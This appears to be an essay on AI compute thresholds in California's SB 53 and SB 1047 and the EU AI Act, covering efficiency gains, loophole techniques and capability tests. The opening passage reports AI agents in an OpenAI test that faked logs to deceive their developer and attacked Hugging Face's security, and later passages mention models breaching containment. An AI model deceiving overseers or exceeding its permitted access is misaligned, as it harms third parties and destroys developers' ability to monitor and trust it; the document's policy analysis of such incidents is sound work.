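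A fourth category, which does not require actual harm, covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents' faked logs come close to this description. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, so someone could argue that the test was not designed to bring out deception. The result would then depend on the word "materially", which sets a standard rather than a rule. The attack would not have been clearly reportable even for a model trained with far more than 10^26 operations.

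The next month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. These incidents would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The amendment would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face only if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, or if California also lowered the compute threshold.

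Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill's broader definition of a safety incident supports his claim. But its final version also covered newly trained models only if their training used more than 10^26 operations. If the compute threshold kept the incident outside SB 53, it would probably have kept it outside SB 1047 too.

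Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the AI Act, and note that the company told the EU's AI Office about it. But the EU has both a lower compute threshold than California and its own definition of a serious incident, so the comparison doesn't show which of California's two tests led to the different outcome.

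In September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites AI agents that worked to defeat AI companies' security measures, and people's apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. The Government Operations Agency produced the review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

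The recommendations would address both possible causes. The 18 November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), proposes broader incident reporting and independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, so the state would rely less on the compute threshold.

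SB 53's definition of an incident would probably have excluded the Hugging Face attack regardless of the models' training compute. The compute threshold may also have excluded it, as McCandlish said, but checking that would require OpenAI's training-compute totals for the models involved. The attack is therefore good evidence that SB 53 is under-inclusive, but much weaker evidence that 10^26 is the wrong threshold.

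### Small open models and biological models

Some dangerous systems are so far below both thresholds that lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 would make little difference. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026, University of Toronto researchers built a demonstration worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It used publicly available AI models that run on local machines, and it could change its strategy as it spread.

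Under the Commission's formula, a dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 460 billion parameters to reach 10^26 operations, and about 46 billion to reach 10^25. A 460-billion-parameter model is far too big for an ordinary computer, and a 46-billion-parameter model would strain most of them.

A law meant to cover the most advanced models should miss the ones in the worm. Lawmakers trying to prevent dangerous uses might want to cover them, but it isn't clear that regulating their developers would help. As Wiener told Mission Local, countless open models are already available for anyone to download and change, and many come from overseas. Matias and Zhang instead call for independent reporting of incidents, which could reveal a dangerous use without anyone having to classify the model first.

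Specialised biological models present a harder case. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The Commission's formula, which fits Evo 2's design only roughly, gives:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

Evo 2's training compute was less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about a forty-fifth of California's, but the model is among the most advanced in its field. In 2025, researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory.

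Whether the cutoff is wrong to miss Evo 2 depends on how much the model would help someone make a weapon. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data to make misuse harder, and turning a design into a working virus still takes laboratory skill. But anyone can download the model and train it further. California's executive order does not settle this, because it refers to "AI products" in general, and people who tried to make bioweapons with AI may have used ordinary chatbots.

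Lowering the general threshold to cover such models would catch too many others. A threshold of 10^23 operations would catch Evo 2, but also at least 200 other models that Epoch AI had counted by 2025. The revoked federal order instead set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the Treasury's investment rule set one of 10^24. Evo 2 exceeds both. A biological threshold would also catch some models by mistake. For example, a model that designs enzymes for washing powder could exceed 10^23 operations but be little use to anyone planning an attack.

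### Sorting real models

The table shows how California's threshold applies to real models, assuming the threshold is meant to cover the most advanced general-purpose models at release.

| | Should be caught | Should not be caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Caught: above 10^26** | Grok 3, in February 2025 | No confirmed case |
| **Missed: 10^26 or below** | Some Claude models released in 2026, which Anthropic has not named | The model with 600 million parameters and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's examples |

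Only the bottom right cell is easy to fill, because developers of small models often publish their parameters and training tokens. The top right cell is empty because a company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model has little reason to say so. Such models may exist, and Grok 3 would belong in that cell if xAI released it unchanged today.

Grok 3 is probably not the only model in the top left cell. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's Astra models. The group says that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including some on the danger of losing control of a model. The group treats the Astra models as covered by SB 53, but outsiders can't confirm that they belong in this cell without knowing their training compute.

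For a law aimed at dangerous abilities, filling in the table would also require test results for each model. Evo 2 and the models in the Toronto worm would then be candidates for the bottom left cell. Incident reports could help identify others, but SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law. Without the secret totals, nobody outside the companies and their regulators can calculate what share of frontier models the threshold misses, or what share of the models it catches are caught by mistake.

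## Does a fixed number stay accurate, and who may change it?

A compute threshold that sorts models well when lawmakers adopt it can sort them badly a few years later. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the Institute for Law & AI treats this as a form of misspecification, which occurs when a law relies on a proxy that fails to serve the law's purpose. A law that started with a good proxy can become misspecified later.

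A compute threshold can lose accuracy because technology changes or because people design around its wording. Two of the article's examples show these problems in an older statute and a treaty. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 added royalties to the price of digital recorders, but its definitions left out music stored on computer hard drives. An early MP3 player, the Rio, copied its music from hard drives, so an appeals court held that the act did not cover it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then got around the ban by planning missiles that would come down before completing an orbit.

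### Better training methods

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given test score about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. The estimate was based on more than 200 test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means the compute needed would halve about every six months.

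At eight months per halving, two years contain three halvings. Matching a model that took 10^26 operations at the start would then take:

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

Conversely, a model trained with 10^26 operations by the newer methods would match one trained with 8 × 10^26 by the old ones. A legislature that left its threshold at 10^26 for two years would in effect have raised it eightfold. The result depends heavily on the rate:

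| Halving time | Compute needed after two years to match an original 10^26 model | Effective rise in a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 28 times |
| 6 months | 6.3 × 10^24 | 16 times |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 8 times |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 times |

If compute needs have halved every eight months since the 10^26 figure first appeared in October 2023, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26 model from October 2023 with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. Anthropic has disclosed that some of its leading models took less than 10^26 operations, which also suggests that compute needs have fallen, but without totals the disclosure is not enough to confirm the rate.

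*The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of 200. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, cheaper computing explains a factor of four. Better methods would explain the remaining factor of 50, or about 2.7 per year. This rough estimate is close to 2.8 per year, which is what an eight-month halving of the compute needed would give.

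The rate may differ between models. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over an earlier design grew with the size of the training run. Progress for small models was much slower. A regulator that cut the thresholds of 10^23 and 10^26 by the same percentage every year would probably get at least one of them wrong.

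Lawmakers also have to decide which way to move the number. To cover models that could help a novice build a weapon, they have to lower it as training becomes more efficient. But they may have to raise it if they want to cover only the leading models, because companies' largest training runs keep growing. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that an unchanged compute threshold will soon be both over- and under-inclusive, since more companies can afford to pass it while the models below it become more capable. The dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic over a threshold of 10^25 arose partly for this reason.

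### Capability that the count leaves out

Developers can also gain capability in ways that add little or nothing to the total. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four:

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Treatment in the EU and California |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning of an existing model | No fixed figure | Both count it |
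| Model reuse, in which a new model learns from an older one | Up to about tenfold | EU developers need not count the older model's training if they distil from it; SB 53 does not specify |
| Model expansion, which adds untrained parameters to a trained model | 20% to 76% | The EU counts both stages, and California probably does |
| Extra computation each time someone uses the model | About a hundredfold, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request | Neither counts it |

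Fine-tuning matters mainly if a law ignores it, as the 2023 executive order might have done. A company could then train a model to just below the threshold, continue training it, and call the rest fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to catch this without counting every small adjustment, so they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that measurably improves a model in general. They treat a 2% fall in error as measurable and use a scaling law in which error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. Under that law, a 2% fall requires compute to grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144. They round this up and propose counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute.

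Most fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the original compute, so the proposal would spare the makers of tens of thousands of adapted models. But a developer could stop at 14%. The test also measures general error, while a lawmaker may care about one dangerous skill. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that some methods have greatly improved particular abilities with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

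Distillation is harder to deal with. Suppose a company trains a "teacher" model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it private and sells a "student" model trained on the teacher's output with 5 × 10^25. In California, the company is a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, whether or not it releases that model. But it does not have to publish a transparency report for the student, which is the model the public uses.

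The tenfold estimate for model reuse is an upper figure, and some of the examples behind it concern model size instead of training compute. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than the model it was distilled from. Pistillo and Villalobos find that the best distilled models use 60% less compute than ordinary models that perform equally well, a 2.5-fold reduction. With a related technique called kickstarting, a new model trained using several specialised teacher models matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, then outperformed it.

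They suggest either covering every student model whose teacher is above the threshold or dividing the threshold by ten for reused models. New York's original act took roughly the first approach, but amendments removed it. Under either remedy, someone must decide how much learning from another model counts as reuse, which is difficult when ordinary web text already contains a lot of AI output.

Model expansion does less to keep a model under a threshold if the law adds up the compute from every stage, because the total then leaves out only the compute that expansion actually saved. If expansion halves the compute needed, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch takes 8 × 10^25 and stays below California's threshold.

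A training threshold is least suited to computation done when a model is used, which it doesn't count. One simple way to use more of this computation is to have a model write many answers and keep the best. On one mathematics test, generating ten times as many answers helped about as much as using five times as much training compute. By the estimate in the table, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 if each request used a thousand times the usual computation. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding.

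Somebody has to pay for the extra computation at every request, so the method suits a few valuable tasks better than a service with millions of users. An attacker's search for a flaw in a bank's software might be one such task. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra computation into training compute and add it to the total. Developers would then be much less certain of the total in advance, because users partly decide how long a model works on a request.

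### Do developers train just below the line?

Developers could use these techniques to avoid a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos support the size of the savings with experiments, but they give no example of a developer using a technique for legal reasons. Companies have commercial reasons to use all four, since shorter training runs cost less and smaller models are cheaper to run. The Claude models below 10^26 are also weak evidence of avoidance, because Anthropic disclosed them itself and wants a lower threshold.

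Economists usually look for avoidance by checking for bunching, an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a line. In France, many legal duties, such as setting up a works council and following a special procedure for large layoffs, begin when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a pile-up just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the cost of these duties to firms was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

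Some of those firms may have been larger than they reported. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared the staff numbers that firms declared with payroll records and concluded that many firms under-reported their staff. An AI developer could also lower its reported total by changing how it counts. A company that plans to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations could shorten the training run, or it could decide that training its reward model doesn't count.

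Nobody can yet run the French test on AI models, because it needs many cases of known size. Few models are near 10^26 operations, and developers rarely publish their totals. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 10^26 operations would raise a model's error by about 1.4%, while cutting it from 5 × 10^26 would raise the error by about 27%. These figures are rough, but they suggest that any bunching would come from companies already planning runs close to the threshold. California's duties for small companies are also light, so those companies have little reason to accept even a 1.4% increase in error.

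The best-documented response to a technical limit in AI is Nvidia's response to US export controls on chips. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, in China. The department extended the controls to those chips a year later. Companies in the AI industry will therefore design a product around a legal limit if enough money depends on it. But access to the Chinese market was worth far more to Nvidia than avoiding a transparency report would be to a model developer, so the case is better evidence of how companies might respond to heavy duties than of how they might respond to SB 53.

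### The US limit on supercomputer exports

The US government has tried to regulate computing by a number before. From the early 1990s, it restricted exports of powerful computers that other countries might use to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It measured them in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, which is a speed, unlike training compute. The main limits were:

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
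|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian users, 2,000 for military users |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 for civilian users, 6,500 for military users |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | Replaced by a different measure |

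The first two figures defined a "supercomputer", and the later ones covered exports to a group of countries including China, Russia and India. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, records seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase.

Officials could raise the limit quickly, but ordinary computers still caught up. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), the rule that raised the limit to 1,500 took effect on the day of publication because the usual notice and public comment did not apply to a foreign-affairs function. The Arms Control Association reported that by 1999 the White House was planning reviews every six months. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which means many would have exceeded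 the 1996 civilian limit.

Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster, a problem that raising the number could not solve. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Government and industry experts told the auditors that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure. Experts disagreed about whether clusters made the controls pointless. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that a cluster was not as useful as a single powerful machine, and GAO noted that some countries had trouble building clusters.

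The evidence for the revisions was often poor. The government justified the 2002 limit by predicting that ten named companies would soon sell machines of about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making them. Officials had relied on information from the industry, whose lobby group had asked for the increase. An agency updating a compute threshold would have a similar problem, because the companies it regulates have most of the information about training efficiency.

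The government gave up MTOPS in April 2006, more than five years after the auditors had called it invalid. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula treated cheap systems built from ordinary processors as equivalent to specialised ones with more military value. It also counted simple operations that could make a computer's scientific ability look up to twice as great as it was. The new formula counted only high-precision calculations, and weighted specialised "vector" processors at 0.9 and others at 0.3.

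Clusters don't defeat a training-compute threshold in the same way, because training compute is a total across all the chips. Distillation and extra computation at the time of use are closer parallels, because they also add capability that the measure doesn't count. Officials kept raising the export limit because they saw little point in restricting machines that foreign buyers could get elsewhere, whereas a compute threshold meant to guard against a fixed danger would need to fall over time.

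### Who may change the number

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends including a way to update thresholds because they become outdated. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold under Article 51(3) of the AI Act by delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers that the Act grants. It must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. As of July 2026, the Commission had not changed the figure of 10^25.

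The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set California's compute threshold from 2027. If the agency had adopted no figure by then, 10^26 would have stayed in force. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the agency could have changed only the compute figures. The $100 million minimum training cost was in the statute, so changing it would have taken a new law.

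SB 53 leaves any update to the legislature. An earlier version let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed this power as another concession to the bill's opponents and relied instead on annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that these recommendations take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

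*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of required reports, listed no recommendations in August 2026. If the department meets its first deadline of 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes a bill that year, the new figure would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make the bill urgent. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a figure that was accurate when recommended would be almost three times too high when it took effect.

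Congress tried a compromise between these for supercomputers. A 1997 statute set a level of 2,000 MTOPS but allowed the executive branch to substitute another. By 2006 the president had to send Congress a report covering foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security 60 days before a change. The reports were often thin. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that even the report introducing the new formula did not fully meet the requirements. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that agencies often treat mandatory reviews as a formality. California's annual review will help only if the department has good information and legislators act on it.

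### What courts allow US agencies to do

To change a threshold, a federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them. This can take from several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. White House review of an economically important rule typically adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, and the Commerce Department waived the normal 30-day wait when it extended its chip controls in 2023.

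The Supreme Court has also made agencies' definitions easier to challenge. Until 2024, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

A case about electric motors shows the difference. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition as reasonable. Today a court could choose the manufacturers' definition if it thought that was the better reading. A law that regulated "frontier models" without saying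 who sets the number could lead to the same dispute. Congress can largely avoid that dispute by expressly authorising an agency to set and update the figure.

The major questions doctrine also limits agencies. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, courts have required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical agency that has power to define frontier models and uses a compute threshold for ten years. If a new kind of AI then became highly capable with little training compute, and the agency added a capability condition in response, a court might hold that Congress had never clearly authorised the expansion.

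An agency with explicit power to change the number therefore has a stronger legal basis for lowering it from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 than for replacing compute with another measure. The history of MTOPS suggests that the agency may eventually need to replace the measure. Congress could expressly authorise it to change the measure as well as the number, but officials would then have wide discretion over which companies to regulate.

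### What each revision costs

A number that an agency can update combines a standard with a rule. The Commission has to apply the standard by judging what "the state of the art" requires. Developers don't have to make that judgement, because the rule they follow is a single figure at any given time. This division makes sense if the agency can compare many companies' models, while each developer knows mainly its own.

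Developers plan months ahead, however, so each revision makes them less certain which rules will apply. Suppose a company in California orders chips for a run of 6 × 10^25 operations, and the legislature lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 before the run ends. The company could become a frontier developer partway through, with duties it had not budgeted for. The four increases in the export limit between 2000 and 2002 were easier for companies to adjust to, because each one freed exporters from a restriction instead of imposing new duties.

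Less frequent revisions protect plans but leave the number further out of date. If compute needs halve every eight months, the error grows like this:

| Time since the last revision | How far the number is out |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 8 times |
| 3 years | 23 times |

Advance notice adds to the delay. If an agency revised the number every year and gave a year's notice, each number would be two years old, and eight times too high, just before its replacement took effect. The agency could protect developers with less delay by applying a new number only to training runs that start after its publication.

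Lawmakers could also write the revisions into the law, for example by halving the threshold every eight months. Developers could calculate the figure for any future date, so the threshold would remain a rule. But the schedule would rely on one estimate of progress. If the compute needed to reach a given capability actually halved every 14 months, the schedule would cut the threshold from 10^26 to about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years, when a cut to 1.7 × 10^25 would have matched actual progress. The law would then cover many models less capable than those lawmakers meant to cover.

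### Thresholds relative to the largest run

Another way to keep a number current is to tie it to the largest training run so far. A law might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that such a threshold would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. They expect fixed thresholds to cover more new models each year, with a total of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

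A relative threshold suits a law about the leading models and keeps a regulator's workload manageable. The threshold never falls, because the size of the largest run so far can only grow. A developer that starts a run below the threshold will therefore not exceed it later unless it adds compute.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far works badly in a law about a fixed danger. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can help a novice make a biological weapon, and the largest run so far used 10^27. The threshold is 10^26, so the law covers the model. If a rival then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and the law no longer covers the next model trained with 2 × 10^26, though it is just as dangerous. One company could even free its competitors from regulation with a single large, wasteful run.

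A relative threshold doesn't make compute a better measure of capability either. If the largest recent runs took about 10^27 operations, as Sacks said, a threshold set at a tenth of that would be 10^26, California's present figure, which does not cover some of the leading Claude models.

Developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which is usually secret. A regulator could solve this by collecting the totals confidentially and publishing one threshold each January. That threshold would work as an ordinary rule for the year. The Commission already receives these figures from developers above its threshold, but California would have to start collecting them.

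## Would a capability test or a regulator's judgement do better?

Lawmakers can keep a compute threshold current by updating it, but compute remains an indirect measure of the capability or danger that worries them. They could instead write a standard that refers directly to capability or danger, and let a regulator decide which models meet it. The EU already does this in part. Crossing its compute threshold creates only a presumption that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class, and the European Commission can place a model in that class however little compute its training used.

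### How the Commission designates a model

The process starts when the Commission learns about a model. Its AI Office monitors the market, and developers must notify the Commission of models with high impact capabilities. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also send the Commission a formal warning called a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an online copy of the panel's rules, requires a simple majority of members, at least 31 of the 60, to issue an alert.

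An alert lets the Commission investigate the model but doesn't classify it. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Commission can also act without an alert.

It then has to decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. Three concern how the developer made the model: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute. A fourth covers the kinds of input and output the model handles. A fifth covers test results, the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. The last two concern the model's reach, meaning its impact on the EU market and its number of registered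 users.

The annex gives the criteria no weights and sets no pass mark. Its only number applies to one of the seven criteria: a model is presumed to have a high market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The European Commission has given capability evaluations, user numbers, scalability and access to tools as examples of what it will consider. A developer might guess from these examples that parameters and data will matter less, but it couldn't rely on that guess.

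Suppose a company pays to train a model, knowing only that its compute, 8 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the presumption. It releases the model in March, and in June users discover that the model is unexpectedly good at finding flaws in software. The panel sends an alert in September, and the Commission designates the model in December. Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, the company must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

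The Commission can also designate a model that already qualified if its developer failed to report it, according to *Recital 113*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of part of the Act's preamble. Such a developer has less reason to complain that the designation was a surprise.

So far, the Commission has used its new powers mainly to gather information. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that panel members, who took office in June 2026, contributed questions to formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked about every case of a model breaching containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. When the panel met on 23 November, it was still defining its first projects. No qualified alert or designation under Annex XIII has been confirmed, so it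 is too early to say how the Commission will weigh the criteria or how long it will take to decide.

### What SB 1047 asked developers to predict

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 used a narrower test of equivalence. It covered a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if the model "could reasonably be expected" to match a 2024 model above that figure on commonly used benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks).

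A developer planning a run of 4 × 10^25 operations would have had to forecast its own model's scores, decide which benchmarks were "commonly used", and estimate how a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have scored on them. But no such model is known to have existed. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, and Grok 3 did not appear until February 2025. The developer could have extrapolated from the 2024 models, since 10^26 is only about twice the compute of the largest, but another company could reasonably have extrapolated differently.

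A developer had to make its forecast early because its duties applied during training. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains that a developer that could not yet claim an exemption had to follow a protocol for preventing "critical harm" during training, and keep following it until it could run the tests needed for an exemption. The word "reasonably" gave some protection to a careful developer whose forecast was wrong. But by the time a court decided what had been reasonable, the finished model's scores would have been known.

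The clause would also have covered models trained with less and less compute as training methods improved. At the estimated rates of improvement, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would take between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations two years later. The clause therefore might or might not have covered a company planning a run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026.

In *SB 1047*, an interview published by the venture capital firm a16z, the investor Anjney Midha objected that a compute threshold fixed at a 2024 level would soon cover many models besides the largest and hurt start-ups. This is a good objection to a law meant to regulate only the leading models, but it is weaker if the law is meant to regulate any model that reaches a fixed level of danger.

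### The case for judging capability or risk

In his message vetoing the final version of SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom argued for looking past compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a Transformer article that disagrees with the message, quotes its central question: whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations, or whether "we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), Newsom added that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones or more so.

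Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, although it relies even more heavily on compute to define a frontier model than the final SB 1047 did. SB 53 imposes lighter duties, so he may have objected less to using compute than to the heavy duties SB 1047 attached to it.

Some later events support the veto message. A regulator that judged capability could have covered the leading Claude models of 2026 without knowing that they took less than 10^26 operations to train. It could also exempt a large model whose outdated methods left it weak. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives another example, OpenAI's o1, which came out around the time of the veto and gave better answers when it had more time to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered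 it.

A regulator's judgement can also take account of new evidence. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, another part of the AI Act's preamble, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full abilities better after its release. Such discoveries do not affect the model's compute total, which changes only if the developer trains it further.

The Commission's discretion is still limited, because it can designate only general-purpose models. It would struggle to designate Evo 2, the model trained on DNA sequences, even if the panel thought it dangerous. A law meant to cover such models would need a wider definition as well as a regulator willing to act.

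A standard based on risk would target the law more closely than one based on capability, because officials could exempt a highly capable model that was demonstrably safe. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that risk is even harder to measure. It also describes a definition based on knowledge, which would cover models that regulators don't yet understand. Similarly, a chemical missing from the US Environmental Protection Agency's list is legally "new", and its maker needs clearance to produce it. An AI model could leave the regulated class once officials understood it, which would suit a law meant to produce evidence. But every new model would be missing from such a list, including thousands of tiny ones, so someone would still have to choose which models to study and decide when they had learned enough.

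In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation proposed a national definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that the law addresses. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing, to write the definition in consultation with companies and update it regularly. A single federal definition could keep different laws from diverging.

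The proposal is meant to make the definition follow dangerous capabilities while keeping the class of models it covers relatively small. It may be impossible to do both if those capabilities spread to many models. The proposal also doesn't specify whether officials would publish exact test scores or judge each model individually, and that choice would largely determine how well developers could plan.

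### Uncertainty and the cost of testing

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, criticize compute thresholds as over- and under-inclusive. They think a threshold may also push developers away from designs that need a lot of compute for reasons unrelated to safety, or lead them to stop training at the threshold and release a less reliable model. But they still insist on clear criteria, because a qualitative test with several parts "would create too much uncertainty and chill innovation".

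They do not measure this chilling effect, which would depend on the duties at stake. A start-up that might have to publish a short report will probably train its model anyway, but investors could refuse to pay for the training if the start-up might have to wait months for permission to release the model. The EU reduces the uncertainty by combining the seven criteria in Annex XIII with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The criteria create uncertainty mainly for developers below the threshold, and most of their models are too weak for the Commission to consider.

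Transformer objects to the cost of testing. If dangerous capability alone decided which models to regulate, someone would have to test every new model, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous. If a thorough set of tests cost $500,000 per model, testing the 201 models that Epoch AI had identified above 10^23 FLOP by 2025 would cost about $100 million. Testing only the 30 or so above 10^25 FLOP would cost about $15 million. Large companies could afford the tests much more easily than start-ups.

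Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, criticised compute-based AI law in June 2026. Yo Shavit, who has worked on policy there, has defended compute limits as protection for smaller models. Their disagreement reflects two uses of a threshold. A compute threshold can be a poor measure of which large models are dangerous and still let developers of small models easily and reliably tell that their models are exempt.

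The EU's approach lets officials and the panel look for models that seem worrying instead of testing every model. This spares small developers most of the burden of testing, but they lose the certainty of exemption that a compute threshold would give them. Officials will also tend to examine models that have already attracted attention, so a dangerous model with few users could go unnoticed.

### How reliable are the tests?

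Even a fairly accurate test can misclassify many models. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test identifies 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It would miss two dangerous models and flag the other eight, along with 19 harmless ones, so about 70% of the flagged models would be harmless.

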